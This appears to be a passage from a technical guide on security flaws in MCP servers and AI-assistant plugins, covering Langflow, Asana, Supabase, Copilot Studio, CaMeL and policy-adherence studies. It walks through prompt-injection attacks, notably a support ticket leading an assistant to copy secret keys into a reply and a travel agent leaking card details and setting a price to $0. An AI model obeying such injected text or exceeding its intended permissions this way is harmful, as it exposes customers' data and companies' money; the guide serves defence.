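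IBM's *Unauthenticated Superuser Token Issuance via Auto-Login Endpoint* (2026) describes a web address in Langflow that gave anyone who asked a superuser token valid for 365 days. Langflow's rules for requests from other websites were also too permissive, so a malicious web page might have been able to steal a token from a visitor. IBM, which receives reports of flaws in Langflow, announced a repair in July 2026 and told users to upgrade to version 1.10.1.

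On October 28, IBM published a bulletin that included CVE-2026-93680, an authentication flaw with a score of 9.8. It affects every version from 1.0.0 to 1.12.8, including those released after the July repair. The Hacker News' *Critical Langflow Flaws Could Let Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code on Servers* (2026) quotes IBM's description of one flaw in the bulletin as "an incomplete remediation of an auto-login security control". Trent (2026), in *MCP as the New Attack Surface*, identifies that flaw as CVE-2026-93680 and explains that earlier fixes shortened the life of the token but still let anonymous visitors obtain one. If so, the fixes achieved little, because an attacker could request another token.

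Version 1.13.0, released on October 22, turns automatic login off by default, and IBM offers no workaround for older versions. According to The Hacker News, the bulletin doesn't make clear whether servers that had already turned the setting off were vulnerable. The US cybersecurity agency CISA had not added the flaw to its list of exploited vulnerabilities by October 30. Cornelißen (2026), in *Langflow*, still advises anyone whose installation was open to the internet to replace the model provider and database keys stored in it. That seems sensible, since upgrading doesn't invalidate a key someone has already copied.

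### Session numbers and hidden tools

A server can require a login and then fail to authenticate later requests, for example by accepting a session number as proof of who is calling. Remote servers could issue these numbers before the July 2026 version of MCP. Bright Security's *MCP Session ID as Authentication* explains that the number should only identify the session a request belongs to, and that the server still has to authenticate every request.

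A faulty server checks the user's token only when the session starts, then accepts any request with the right session ID. The ID then works like a password, but developers may not protect it as carefully. Someone who finds it in a log file or intercepts it can make calls as that user without the token.

To prevent this, the server should verify the token on every request and then check that the session belongs to the token's owner. If it checks only that the token is valid, one customer can log in normally and use another customer's session number. The server should run the same checks on the basket handles that replaced session numbers.

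Another mistake is to check the caller's role when listing tools but not when calling them. Suppose the shop's server has a `refund_order` tool for staff. The code for `tools/list` leaves it off the list that customers receive, but the code for `tools/call` only checks whether the tool exists, so a customer who calls `refund_order` by name gets the refund.

PortSwigger classes this flaw as specific to the protocol, but many websites have made a similar mistake by hiding a button without protecting the page behind it. An attacker may find the hidden tool's name in public source code or documentation, or guess it. Ordinary testing through an assistant could easily miss the flaw, because a model is unlikely to call a tool that isn't on its list. Ideally, the server uses the same code to decide which tools to list and which calls to accept.

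Langflow had a more serious version of this problem. IBM's *Unauthenticated Cross-User MCP Resource Access and Tool Execution* describes an MCP address where callers without a login could list the private tools in other users' projects, run them with superuser privileges, and read those projects' files. The owners had set up OAuth for these projects, but this address let callers bypass the ownership check.

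Trent advises companies to request a list of tools from their internal servers without logging in, and to treat any server that returns one as a problem. This is a quick test for missing authentication, but it can't show that a server is safe, because a server may block requests for the list and still accept calls to the tools. A tester should also try to call a tool without logging in, and to call a staff tool from a customer's account.

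### Changing one invoice number

Checking a caller's role isn't enough when every customer may use the same tool. The shop gives all its customers a tool called `get_invoice`, which has one argument, `invoice_id`. Ana is customer 17 and owns invoice 5001. Ben is customer 18 and owns invoice 5002. When Ana's assistant calls the tool, the server verifies her token and runs this query with the invoice number from the call:

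```
SELECT total, address FROM invoices WHERE id = ?
```

The query has a parameter, so nobody can use the invoice number to inject SQL. But if Ana changes 5001 to 5002, she receives Ben's total and home address. The server knew that Ana was calling and that customers may read invoices, but it never checked whether this invoice was hers. Adding the owner to the query provides the missing check:

```
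SELECT total, address FROM invoices WHERE id = ? AND customer_id = ?
```

The server takes the invoice number from the tool call and the customer number from the verified token.

| Caller | Requested invoice | Original query returns | Repaired query returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, customer 17 | 5001 | Ana's invoice | Ana's invoice |
| Ana, customer 17 | 5002 | Ben's invoice | Nothing |
| Ben, customer 18 | 5002 | Ben's invoice | Ben's invoice |

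The customer number must not be an argument of the tool. If it were, Ana could send Ben's customer number, 18, with invoice number 5002, and the query would return his invoice again. PluginLab made this mistake with its login codes. The server should also give the same reply whether an invoice doesn't exist or belongs to someone else, so that callers can't discover which invoice numbers are in use.

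The check works equally well against prompt injection. A hostile product review might lead Ana's assistant to request invoice 5002, but the server would still use Ana's customer number and return nothing. The check wouldn't prevent a theft like Rehberger's, in which the assistant sends out data that its user is allowed to read.

According to Help Net Security's *Attackers using Langflow flaw for credential harvesting (CVE-2026-55255)* (2026), Langflow before version 1.9.2 did not check who owned a workflow, so any logged-in user could run another user's workflow by putting its identifier in a request. Researchers at the security company Sysdig saw an attacker use the flaw on June 25, 2026, to run other people's workflows with a prompt that asked for the keys stored in them.

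The same attacker put much more effort into another Langflow flaw that let them run code. Sysdig's researchers point out that on a single company's own server, running code already gives an attacker everything the missing ownership check does. The missing check matters more on a hosted service that isolates each customer's code in a sandbox. Code running in one sandbox can't by itself get into another, but Langflow would run the victim's workflow for the attacker, using the victim's credentials.

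### Data crossing between companies at Asana

Companies that sell online software usually store many customers' data in one system, which has to keep each customer organisation, or tenant, from seeing the others' data. Asana, a project management service, released an MCP server on May 1, 2025, so that assistants such as ChatGPT and Copilot could work with its customers' projects. A bug in the server potentially exposed one organisation's data to users in another.

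UpGuard, a security company that published parts of Asana's notice to customers, writes that the bug appears to have been in the server from its release. Asana discovered it about five weeks after the release, on June 4, took the server offline and corrected the code. It notified customers on June 16, and according to Mashable's *Asana bug in AI feature may have exposed data to other users* (2025), the server was online again the next day.

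According to Nudge Security, Asana estimated that the incident affected about 1,000 customers. Asana notified every customer with at least one user of the MCP server, so the estimate probably counts organisations whose data the bug could have exposed, rather than confirmed leaks. The data was limited to what the MCP user had permission to see, and could include tasks, project details, team information, comments and uploaded files. TechRadar's *Asana admits one of its AI features might have exposed your data* says that the tool "was leaking data for a month", which is more definite than Asana's own statements.

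Asana blamed a bug in its own code, and Nudge Security notes that no outside hack caused the exposure. In the statements quoted by UpGuard and the press, Asana didn't say which check had failed or whether anyone had seen another organisation's data. It may have told individual customers more, because it offered them a form to request a list of their users whose data others might have read.

The security company Adversa AI says the leak happened because the server cached answers and reused them without checking which organisation they belonged to. This is plausible, because if a server stores an answer under the text of the question alone, two companies that ask for "overdue tasks" can receive the same list. But Asana's quoted statements don't mention a cache, so the explanation is unconfirmed.

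Asana advised customers to review their logs of MCP access and anything their AI tools had generated, and to report data that wasn't theirs. *NewsBites* (2025), a newsletter from the security training organisation SANS, repeated this advice. Such a review could show a company that it had received someone else's data, but not that its own data had gone to another company. To learn that, it had to rely on Asana's records or a report from the recipient. An AI summary could also have combined tasks from two companies without showing where each came from, which would make a leak harder to notice.

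Greg Pollock of UpGuard, quoted by Lyons (2025), recommends strict separation of tenants, minimal permissions for AI systems, and logs of everything, especially the queries that models generate. To separate tenants, the server should take the organisation from the verified login and restrict every database query to it, as the repaired invoice query does with the customer number. The server should also store each cached answer under a label that includes the organisation, and the user as well if permissions differ within the organisation.

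A developer can test whether a server keeps organisations' data separate by setting up two fictional ones with different data. The test sends the same calls from both and fails if either receives the other's data. It should send each call several times, alternating between the organisations, because a cache can return one organisation's data to the other only after storing it.

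## A private database table disclosed through a support ticket

The bug in Asana's server could show people data they had no right to see, but data can also leak through an assistant whose user is authorized to see it. In 2025 the security company General Analysis demonstrated such a leak on a simulated support desk, using the code editor Cursor and the MCP server of Supabase, a company that provides databases for apps. Supabase wrote in its reply that September, *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025), that nobody had reported a customer losing data this way.

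### From the ticket to the secret keys

The simulated company stored its support tickets in one table and the messages belonging to them in another. According to Tansive, which makes software for running AI agents, the same database had a table named `integration_tokens`, with secret keys for other services. Pomerium's *When AI Has Root* describes three parties, each with its own database role, which is a named set of permissions:

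| Who | Role | What the role permits |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | `anon` | Creating their own ticket and messages |
| Human support agent | `support` | Reading and answering tickets, but not reading sensitive tables |
| Developer's assistant | `service_role` | Running any SQL on any table |

The attack had five steps:

1. A customer files a ticket through the public form. Part of the text is addressed to the assistant.
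2. A developer asks Cursor to list the latest tickets. The model queries the database, and the ticket enters its context.
3. The model follows the customer's instructions and reads `integration_tokens`.
4. It adds the contents to the ticket as a new message.
5. The customer opens the ticket and reads the keys.

The customer never connected to the MCP server and didn't need to know any SQL beyond the name of a table. Willison (2025), in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*, writes that the assistant "may be tricked" into leaking the table but gives no success rate, so the demonstration shows that the leak was possible, but not how often a model would have followed the customer's instructions.

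### Why row-level security did not help

The repaired invoice query in the imaginary shop returned only the caller's invoices because its developer had added a condition on the customer number. A developer who forgets that condition in some other query reopens the hole. Row-level security moves the condition into the database. Once a developer switches it on for a table, the database applies a policy such as this one to every query:

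```
CREATE POLICY own_tickets ON support_tickets
USING (customer_id = current_customer());
```

Here `current_customer()` stands for a function that returns the logged-in customer's number. If Ana asks for all tickets, she gets only her own, even if the query is carelessly written. A table with row-level security and no policy returns no rows to an ordinary user, which suits a table of secret keys.

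Some roles, including Supabase's `service_role`, are exempt from row-level security because administrators need to make backups and repair data across all customers. The database applies policies according to the role that runs a query, regardless of whose words led to it. The assistant read the secret keys under an exempt role. When the customer opened the ticket, the policy applied and correctly let them read a message in their own ticket. Row-level security worked as designed both times but did not prevent the disclosure.

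Supabase disputes that its server "bypasses" row-level security and says the protections remain fully enforced, but it concedes that the server ran with higher privileges in this case. The database enforced its policies on every role they covered, which did not include the assistant's. General Analysis, in a passage Willison quotes, described the credential as bypassing row-level security, which seems fair.

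The assistant is the confused deputy in this case. It had the developer's authority over the whole database and used it on behalf of a customer who had authority over only one ticket. Supabase's server couldn't distinguish the customer's query from the developer's, because both arrived as SQL from Cursor with the same credential.

### The lethal trifecta

Three weeks before writing about Supabase, Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, had named three abilities that together let an attacker steal data through an assistant:

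- access to private data, which was the table of keys in the demonstration
- exposure to untrusted text, which was the ticket
- a way to send data out, which was the permission to add a message.

How the attacker got the keys is easy to overlook here because they stayed in the database and only moved to a place where the attacker could read them. Willison points out that a tool can also send data out by requesting a web page, loading an image or giving the user a link to click. Rehberger's theft of an email in 2023 fits the same pattern, since the mailbox held the private data, a hostile web page supplied the instructions and a web address carried out the summary.

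Rehberger needed two plugins for that. Most such attacks also require the user to have combined several plugins, but Supabase's server had all three abilities by itself. So did GitHub's official MCP server, which could read bug reports that anyone can file, access private repositories, and create public proposals for code changes.

Supabase's reply cites the trifecta but restates it "in technical terms" as a language model, automatic tool calls and access to sensitive data. This version omits untrusted text and a way to send data out, which are two of the three things a developer could remove. By this definition, any assistant with access to a private database would be equally dangerous.

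The trifecta only tests for the risk of data theft. The job posting that made Pedro and colleagues' chatbot say there were no jobs needed neither private data nor a way to send data out. An assistant that reads tickets and can delete tables is also dangerous, even if every table is public.

### What each remedy removes

If any one of the three abilities is missing, this kind of theft should fail. The table applies that test to the usual remedies.

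| Remedy | Private data | Untrusted text | Way to send data out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only mode | Remains | Remains | Removed for this server, but other plugins may offer one |
| Limit to one project | Removed for other projects only | Remains | Remains |
| Warnings around results | Remains | Remains | Remains |
| Credential with the end user's rights | Reduced to what that user may see | Remains | Remains |
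| Confirmation by the developer | Remains | Remains | Remains, but a person can refuse the call |
| Test database with invented data | Removed | Removed if the tickets are invented too | Remains |

Read-only mode would have stopped the demonstration at step 4. According to Supabase, the server in this mode runs SQL as a database user that can't write, and disables other tools that make changes, such as the one that publishes code. Willison agrees that this removes the demonstration's way of getting data out, but he still considers a read-only connection to private data an enormous risk. If Cursor can also open web addresses, for instance, the model could leak the keys by including them in an address. Read-only restrictions can also fail. Datadog Security Labs found that Anthropic's reference server for Postgres databases, which was intended to be read-only, let callers run arbitrary SQL.

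Limiting the server to one project keeps it out of the developer's other databases. This would not have helped here, since the tickets and the keys were in the same database, but it would help a company that stored its keys in a separate project.

Supabase's server puts the warnings around query results to tell the model not to follow instructions in the data. They make the assistant less likely to obey such instructions, but don't remove any of its abilities. Supabase admits in its guide that this is "not foolproof". A Hacker News commenter compared it to cleaning up a stranger's program before running it with full privileges, and said they had never seen that work.

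Detection software has a similar weakness, and it can interfere with ordinary tasks. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that adapts its attacks to the defence, tested the filter PIGuard with the model DeepSeek-v4-Pro. The filter stopped every fixed attack, but it cut the share of ordinary tasks the model completed from 89.5% to 54.4%. Adapted attacks still succeeded 8.2% of the time, more often than fixed attacks had with no filter.

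Giving the assistant a credential with fewer rights addresses the cause of the problem. If an assistant answers a customer using that customer's own login, row-level security applies and blocks access to the table of keys. A developer who wants to see everybody's tickets can't use a customer's login, but the simulated company's human support agents already had a role that could read tickets without access to the sensitive tables. If the assistant had used that role, the attacker could not have obtained the keys, but might still have obtained other customers' tickets, because the role could read those and post replies.

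Another commenter on Hacker News proposed a stricter rule, under which an assistant that reads someone's text keeps only the permissions it shares with the text's author. This would have prevented the theft, but the assistant could do very little after reading a list of tickets from 50 customers, because those customers have almost no permissions in common.

Confirming tool calls depends on the developer's attention. Cursor asks before each call, and a developer who asked for a list of tickets should be suspicious of a query on a table of keys. But Supabase expects users to tire of approving calls, and warns that part of a call may be off the screen when they approve it. Some hosts now ask less often. Willison notes in *30 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"* that auto mode, which lets Claude Code proceed without asking about each step, has become the default on several of Anthropic's paid plans.

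### What Supabase changed

A Supabase engineer wrote on Hacker News in July 2025 that the company had added the warnings a few weeks earlier and had begun to recommend read-only mode in its documentation. According to the engineer, the published attacks then stopped working, even against Claude Haiku 3.5, a relatively weak model. The engineer also complained that General Analysis had not followed Supabase's process for reporting flaws or answered its messages.

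The September reply was more self-critical. Its author had first wanted to dispute the test's setup, but then accepted that many people who build apps by prompting a model work directly on the database their customers use. Under the heading "Where We Got It Wrong", the author wrote that the warnings and experiments with detection had reduced the risk but not eliminated it. The company's main advice was never to connect an assistant to production data, meaning the live data of real customers.

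That advice has apparently softened. Snap's *Supabase MCP Server*, a version of the guide for Snap's own installation, permits a connection to production when the task requires it. The developer should then use read-only mode and limit access to one project and as few tools as possible. This is probably more realistic than never connecting to production, but it gives up the only remedy that removes the private data altogether.

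The engineer had also promised finer permissions for access tokens, which took another year. Supabase (2026) began testing them in August and explained that, until then, a personal access token could do anything its owner's account could do, in every project. The first restricted tokens didn't work with the MCP server. Supabase's *Personal Access Tokens* now lists the permission each MCP tool requires, so a token can let an assistant query one project's database but not publish code. These permissions cover the whole database, so they can't grant access to the tickets without also granting access to the keys.

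Two other changes would have done little against this attack. According to NewReleases' *github supabase/mcp mcp-server-supabase-v0.8.0* (2026), a release in April 2026 added advice about row-level security to the tool that lists tables. This may help developers who forgot to enable it, but the simulated company already had. The guide on Snap's site also describes a confirmation step for destructive SQL, which works only in some hosts and can be turned off by users. Adding a message to a ticket destroys nothing, so it might not trigger that step.

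Most of the effective protections are therefore optional. A developer who gives the server write access to live data and approves calls without reading them depends on the model to ignore instructions in a customer's support ticket.

### Keeping untrusted text away from the plan

Supabase recommends a different design, CaMeL, to companies that run the whole system themselves, including the model. CaMeL develops an earlier idea of Willison's and divides the work between two models. A privileged model reads the user's request and the descriptions of the tools, then writes a short program that fixes which tools to call. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text but can't call any tools. For the developer's request, the program might be:

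```
tickets = execute_sql("SELECT subject, message FROM support_tickets LIMIT 10")
summary = quarantined_model("Summarise these tickets", tickets)
show(summary)
```

The privileged model writes all three lines before any ticket is read. A malicious ticket can make the summary wrong or misleading, but it can't add a fourth line that reads the table of keys. The assistant may still have all three abilities of the trifecta, but CaMeL prevents untrusted text from determining which actions the assistant takes.

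A permitted step can still carry the wrong data. For example, an attacker's text might supply the address for an email the user asked for. CaMeL therefore runs the program in an interpreter that records where each value came from and can check a policy before every call. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) compares this with a sandbox, which can allow or block email but can't stop a believable message that contains secrets. The developer has to write the policies, and a poor policy will let the message through.

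The most recent measurements come from *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026), a study of systems in which one agent (a model that can call tools) delegates work to others. The researchers ran 949 attacks on each of five models, without protection and with CaMeL in every agent. They also tested their own extension, multi-CaMeL. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded.

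| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

Nearly all of these attacks failed against the newer models even without CaMeL, so it had little left to prevent. The researchers caution against concluding that GPT-5.5 is immune, because stronger attacks that adapt to their target have succeeded at least sometimes against every leading model tested. CaMeL's advantage is that it protects the plan even when the model doesn't recognise an attack.

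All the attacks that got past ordinary CaMeL exploited the handover between agents. In a separate demonstration, the researchers asked a system to summarise a database of job applicants and send the summary to a colleague on Slack. A planted database entry contained an instruction to email a copy to an outside address. The coordinating agent kept to its plan, but pasted the summary into its instructions for the agent that sends messages. That agent treated the whole text as a request from its user and sent the email too. Multi-CaMeL passes such text in a separate argument that is hidden from the receiving agent's privileged model, and the interpreter blocks any instruction that contains a tool's output.

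The protection makes the system less capable. On a different benchmark of 112 professional tasks, CaMeL lowered the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 and 0.85 points, respectively. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) had described task performance with CaMeL as comparable, which seems optimistic given these figures, at least for systems with several agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues did not enable any policies, so their results measure only the protection of the plan. Policies could block more legitimate tasks.

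Part of the loss arises because the privileged model has to write a program that handles a tool's output before seeing any. The researchers had to add a full description of every tool's output, which plugin developers often don't supply. People also sometimes want the untrusted text to determine what happens, as when a developer asks an assistant to fix whatever problem the newest ticket describes. This is a harder limit, because no model can plan that work in detail without reading the ticket. Such open requests are also the most dangerous. In *AutoDojo*'s banking tasks, attacks on an undefended Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded 66.7% of the time when the user had left the action open, and 13.9% when the user had specified everything.

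Cursor's users can't add CaMeL themselves, because the host has to be built around it. Willison makes the same objection to such designs in general, and advises people who choose their own plugins to avoid combining all three abilities.

### Twelve fields when two would do

A plugin can disclose data without any attacker. Suppose the imaginary shop's order lookup needs to return only the order's status and delivery day, but its developer writes `SELECT *`, which returns every column in the table. The other columns hold the order number, the customer's name, email address, phone number and home address, the card's last digits, a discount code, the supplier's price, a fraud score and staff notes.

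A developer chooses which of these appear on the shop's website, but with a plugin, all twelve enter the model's context and any of them may appear in its reply. A customer who asks why her order is late may learn that the shop suspects her of fraud. Even if the reply includes only the delivery day, the full result may stay in the conversation history, where injected instructions could later cause the model to reveal it.

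Row-level security doesn't help, because it selects rows and not columns, and the row does belong to the customer. The developer should name the columns in the query:

```
SELECT status, delivery_day FROM orders WHERE id = ? AND customer_id = ?
```

Naming the columns also protects against later changes, since `SELECT *` returns any new column added to the table. Instructing the model to keep the other ten fields private would be a much weaker fix. The guide on Snap's site similarly advises people who query live data to use "the narrowest data query that can answer the question".

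When the model writes the SQL itself, the developer can't hard-code the columns in the plugin. The developer can instead limit them in the database with a view, which is a saved query that behaves like a table. The assistant's account can then read a view with the two useful columns, but not the table behind it.

### Error messages with internal details

Failed calls can disclose more than successful ones. If a customer's assistant sends the order lookup a word where it expects a number, the database raises an error. A plugin that returns the error unchanged may reveal the query text, table and column names, the address of an internal machine and the program's installation folder. An error message can also contain the database password, because some programs print all their connection settings when a connection fails.

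These details rarely harm a customer directly, but they help an attacker plan. A stranger could learn mostly table names from Alibaba's RDS server, and the attacker in the Supabase demonstration had to name the table of keys in the ticket. Someone who can provoke errors may be able to collect the same information piece by piece.

Returning nothing but "error" would be safe and not very useful, because a model can often correct its own call if it knows what was wrong. The plugin should write two messages. The model receives one that describes the argument and nothing behind it:

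```
order_id must be a whole number. Reference: 7F3K
```

The server logs the full error under the same reference so that the shop's staff can look it up. An assistant for the public must not have access to that log. Supabase's server is for developers and has a tool that reads logs. Developers find the database's original error messages useful, and a column name reveals nothing secret to a developer who already has full access.

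## Business rules left to the model: a trip booked for nothing

In a logic flaw, every call is well formed and permitted, but the result breaks a business rule, such as a price, a limit or a required order of steps. A plugin that verifies who is calling and returns only the columns the customer needs can still sell a teapot for nothing. Ordinary websites have logic flaws too, but their developers usually write the rules in code. Someone who builds an assistant can instead write them as instructions to the model, and give it tools that would let it break all of them.

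### A travel agent with editable prices

Tenable's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Security Risk* (2025), published on December 11, describes an experiment with such an assistant. Copilot Studio lets employees build agents without programming. Tenable's researchers used it to build a travel agent that handled bookings without human help. They stored the reservations in SharePoint, Microsoft's system for sharing files and lists within a company, and gave the agent three SharePoint actions:

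| Action | Intended use | What else it permitted |
|---|---|---|
| Create item | Book a new trip | No misuse reported |
| Get item | Send customers a summary of their booking | Reading anyone's booking, including card details |
| Update item | Change the dates or the number of guests | Changing the price |

The agent could also look up the prices of extras such as a spa day. It had strict instructions to verify a customer's identity before sharing information or changing a booking, according to Tenable's press release on KBI.Media, *Tenable Research Finds No-Code Agentic AI Can Be Used for Financial Fraud*.

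The researchers first asked the agent what actions it could perform, and it refused to answer. When they presented the same question as part of the agent's own instructions, it listed every action. They then asked for reservations 23 to 25 and received the credit card details for all three. When they asked the agent to change the price of a trip, it used the update action to reduce the price from $1,000 to $0.

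The card details leaked through broken access control, because the tool accepted any reservation number, as the imaginary shop's invoice tool did before its repair. Tenable had chosen the "get item" action over "get items" so that customers would see one reservation at a time, but the agent called the action three times. The free trip was a logic flaw, because customers may change their own reservations but not set the price.

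Tenable used invented customers and cards, but Copilot Studio was real and the agent did change the record. Tenable gives no success rate, so the experiment doesn't show how often such a request would work. SharePoint saved the new price because the agent had permission to edit the whole reservation, and nothing in Tenable's account points to a bug in Microsoft's code.

### Why a schema and a login accept a price of zero

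A schema that requires the price to be a number still accepts zero. If the developer sets a minimum of $1, the customer can ask for a $1 trip. The right price depends on the dates, the number of guests and the extras, which a schema for the price argument alone doesn't contain.

A login check would have protected the other customers' card details but not the price, because the person changing the price may be a real customer editing their own reservation. Row-level security would also permit the change, since the price is in that customer's own row.

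### What Microsoft's controls could catch

A month before Tenable published its results, Directions on Microsoft (2025) described two built-in defences in Copilot Studio, one against injected instructions from users and one against those from outside sources. They evidently didn't stop Tenable's requests. After an earlier data leak from a Copilot Studio agent, researchers writing for the Cloud Security Alliance concluded from their own tests that Microsoft's fix mainly filtered out known injections. Such a filter may not recognise a polite request to correct a price as an injection.

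Companies can also connect an outside service that approves or blocks each tool call before it runs. Visual Studio Magazine's *Copilot Studio Adds Near-Real-Time Security Controls for AI Agents* (2025) reported a public preview in September. A Microsoft notice copied by itelio dated the general release December 10, the day before Tenable's post, but Microsoft's documentation still called the feature a preview in February 2026. An administrator has to set it up. According to the documentation, the service receives the recent conversation, earlier tool results and the values the agent proposes to send. If the service doesn't answer within one second, the call goes ahead unless the administrator has chosen to block it.

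Microsoft (2026) describes three attacks that its Defender service can block. In one, a stranger questions a public chatbot to find out what tools it has. Tenable's attack began the same way, so Defender might have stopped it there. But a customer who guessed that the agent could edit prices could skip that step. To detect the wrong price, Defender would need the correct price to compare it with, and a company that can calculate the correct price could do so in the tool itself.

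Asking the user for confirmation doesn't help much here, because the user is the customer who wants a free trip and will gladly confirm it. Microsoft's *Add Copilot Studio workflows as tools to agents* recommends that agents ask before running a tool that makes changes on the user's behalf, but this setting is off by default. A roadmap entry from Microsoft (2026), published in September, lists an option still in development that would pause chosen tools until a person approves the call. The approval request would appear in the channel where the agent runs, so a company would have to make sure that an employee, not the customer, answers it.

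Microsoft's guide also describes a more useful setting for tools built as workflows. By default the model fills in each argument, but the builder can choose a fixed value or a formula instead. For example, the builder can set the price with a formula so that the customer can't persuade the model to change it.

### One tool for any field, or one for each task

A developer who writes their own plugin can make the same choice when designing its tools. Here are two ways to let customers move a trip:

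```
update_reservation(reservation_id, changes)
change_travel_date(reservation_id, new_date)
```

The first tool saves whatever the model puts in `changes`. The second has no argument for the price, so the server has to work it out:

1. It takes the customer's identity from the login and checks that the reservation is theirs.
2. It checks that the trip is available on the new date.
3. It calculates the price for that date, including guests and extras, from the company's price list.
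4. It returns the new price and, once the customer has accepted it, saves the date and the price together.

| Request | `update_reservation` | `change_travel_date` |
|---|---|---|
| Move the trip to a more expensive week | Saves the date and may leave the old price | Saves the date with the new price |
| Set the price to $0 | Saves it | Has no argument for it |
| Mark the trip as paid | Saves it | Has no argument for it |
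| Move the trip to last year | Saves it | Refuses |

The failure in the first row doesn't require an attacker. Even with an honest customer, the company can lose money if the model changes the date without updating the price to match.

Tenable similarly advises companies to limit an agent's write access to particular fields, even if that means splitting up their data. A company could move its prices to a separate list that the agent can read but not edit, and calculate the bill from that list. Narrow tools take more work because the developer has to write one for each task. Each extra tool's description also takes up space in the model's context.

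Narrow tools also don't rule out every logic flaw. Even if the imaginary shop had a separate tool for each step, its customer could still get a discount for three items, remove two of them and keep the discount. The shop therefore has to recalculate the whole price at checkout, based on what is in the basket.

### Paying twice for one teapot

A customer can be charged twice even when the price is right. Suppose the shop has a tool called `pay_order`, and a customer asks her assistant to pay $40 for a teapot. The server charges her card, but the connection breaks before its reply arrives. The host can't distinguish a failed payment from a lost reply. If it resends the call, or the model receives an error message and calls the tool again, the server charges her another $40.

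The July 2026 version of MCP makes this case more important for developers because remote servers can no longer resend messages that a client missed (Model Context Protocol, list of changes, 2026). If the connection breaks, the reply is lost and the client has to send the call again as a new request with a new ID, so the server can't use that ID to recognise a repeat. As with the basket handles, Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) requires an explicit identifier for anything that must persist between requests.

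For payments, that identifier is a unique request key, which programmers usually call an idempotency key. An operation is idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. The shop creates a key when the customer confirms her order, and every attempt to pay for that order carries the same key:

| Event | Without a key | With the key `pay-7c1e` |
|---|---|---|
| First call arrives | Server charges $40 | Server records the key, charges $40 and saves the receipt |
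| Reply gets lost | Customer has paid $40 | Customer has paid $40 |
| Second call arrives | Server charges another $40 | Server finds the key and returns the saved receipt |
| Total charged | $80 | $40 |

The server should refuse a known key that arrives with a different order or amount. It also needs to pass the key to the payment company, because if it crashes after charging the card but before saving the receipt, it will restart with no record of whether the customer paid. The database needs a further safeguard for when two copies of a call arrive at the same moment.

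The model shouldn't invent the key. It might write a new one for the second attempt, which could charge the customer twice, or reuse an old one when the customer wants another teapot. The simplest solution is often to accept only one payment per order, so that the order number serves as the key and a second teapot requires a second order.

MCP doesn't supply its own key. In March, *wip*, a draft code change on GitHub (MarlzRana, 2026), proposed a standard field for one so that hosts could safely repeat a call that had timed out. The proposal was still open in May.

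The new protocol can also cause repeated calls in a second way. A server that needs more information can now stop partway through a call and ask for it, and the client then resends the original call with the answers. TinyFish points out that resuming the call is therefore a retry. A server that charges the card before asking for a delivery address could charge it again when the address arrives. A CometAPI migration guide advises developers to ask such questions before completing a purchase, or to use a request key.

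### Labels that enforce nothing

MCP does let a plugin's developer label each tool. A post on these labels by Model Context Protocol (2026) explains the four that describe a tool's behaviour:

| Label | Meaning | Assumed if missing |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool changes nothing | No |
| `destructiveHint` | Its changes may destroy something, not just add to it | Yes |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating a call with the same arguments is safe | No |
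| `openWorldHint` | The tool deals with outside people or systems | Yes |

A host may use the labels to decide whether to ask the user before a call and whether to repeat a call that failed. But a label is only the developer's claim and doesn't change what the tool does. If the shop's developer labels `pay_order` as safe to repeat without adding a request key, a host that relies on the label may repeat the call and charge the customer twice. If the label is missing, a cautious host won't repeat the call automatically, but the model may still write a new one.

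A malicious server can also label a tool read-only and then delete the user's files. Hosts must therefore treat labels as untrusted unless they trust the server. During the original review, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked how a host could use information it couldn't trust. The maintainers decided to call every label a hint, and they write that labels "aren't enforcement".

Even accurate labels would not have protected Tenable's travel company. An update tool would be labelled destructive because it overwrites data, whether the price it saves is right or wrong.

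### How well models follow written rules

Recent tests suggest that models don't reliably follow a company's policy, so many of these precautions are still needed. *PolicyGuide* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) tested a GPT 5.4 agent on customer service tasks for an airline, a shop and a phone company. A task counted as a success only if the agent completed it correctly in all four attempts, and the agent scored 0.42 on average. The researchers then turned each policy into a chart of required steps and had a second model check the agent's progress against it, which raised the average to 0.62. The score on the phone company's tasks, which depended most on following steps in order, rose from 0.19 to 0.61.

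A failed task doesn't always mean the agent broke a rule, because it may only have left out something it should have done. Newer models may also score higher. But this agent completed its tasks too unreliably for a shop to depend on it for something like charging the right price. Even the checked version failed more than a third of the tasks at least once in four attempts.

The way developers organise the instructions also affects how well an agent follows policy. *Beyond IVR* (2026) tested support agents in 703 conversations and found that a more structured design improved adherence so much that GPT-4o-mini could outperform the larger GPT-4o. These models are old, but the result suggests that a better design can sometimes improve adherence more than a more capable model would.

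Sometimes the model can't follow a rule because it doesn't have the necessary facts. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (Wu and Gong, 2026) studies actions that look appropriate and have the user's approval but break a policy because of facts outside the model's context. For instance, the shop's assistant might approve a refund without knowing that the customer has already had the maximum number this year. The refund tool can look up that number in the database, whereas rewording the model's instructions wouldn't help. Wu and Gong's checker, which simulates an action's effect using the organisation's data, reached 93.0% accuracy in their tests. That is good for a general checker, but a count of refunds should be right every time.

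Code in the plugin can't enforce every rule, because it usually can't see the conversation. For example, a rule may require the assistant to explain a cancellation fee and get the customer's agreement before cancelling. *PolicyGuard* (2026) enforces such rules by putting a second model between the agent and its tools. Before each call that would change data, this model checks the whole conversation and either allows the call or returns a message to the agent listing what is missing. In tests, it caught most violations while blocking about half as many calls as checkers that looked only at the arguments. Because it is still a model, it suits rules about what people said better than rules about money.

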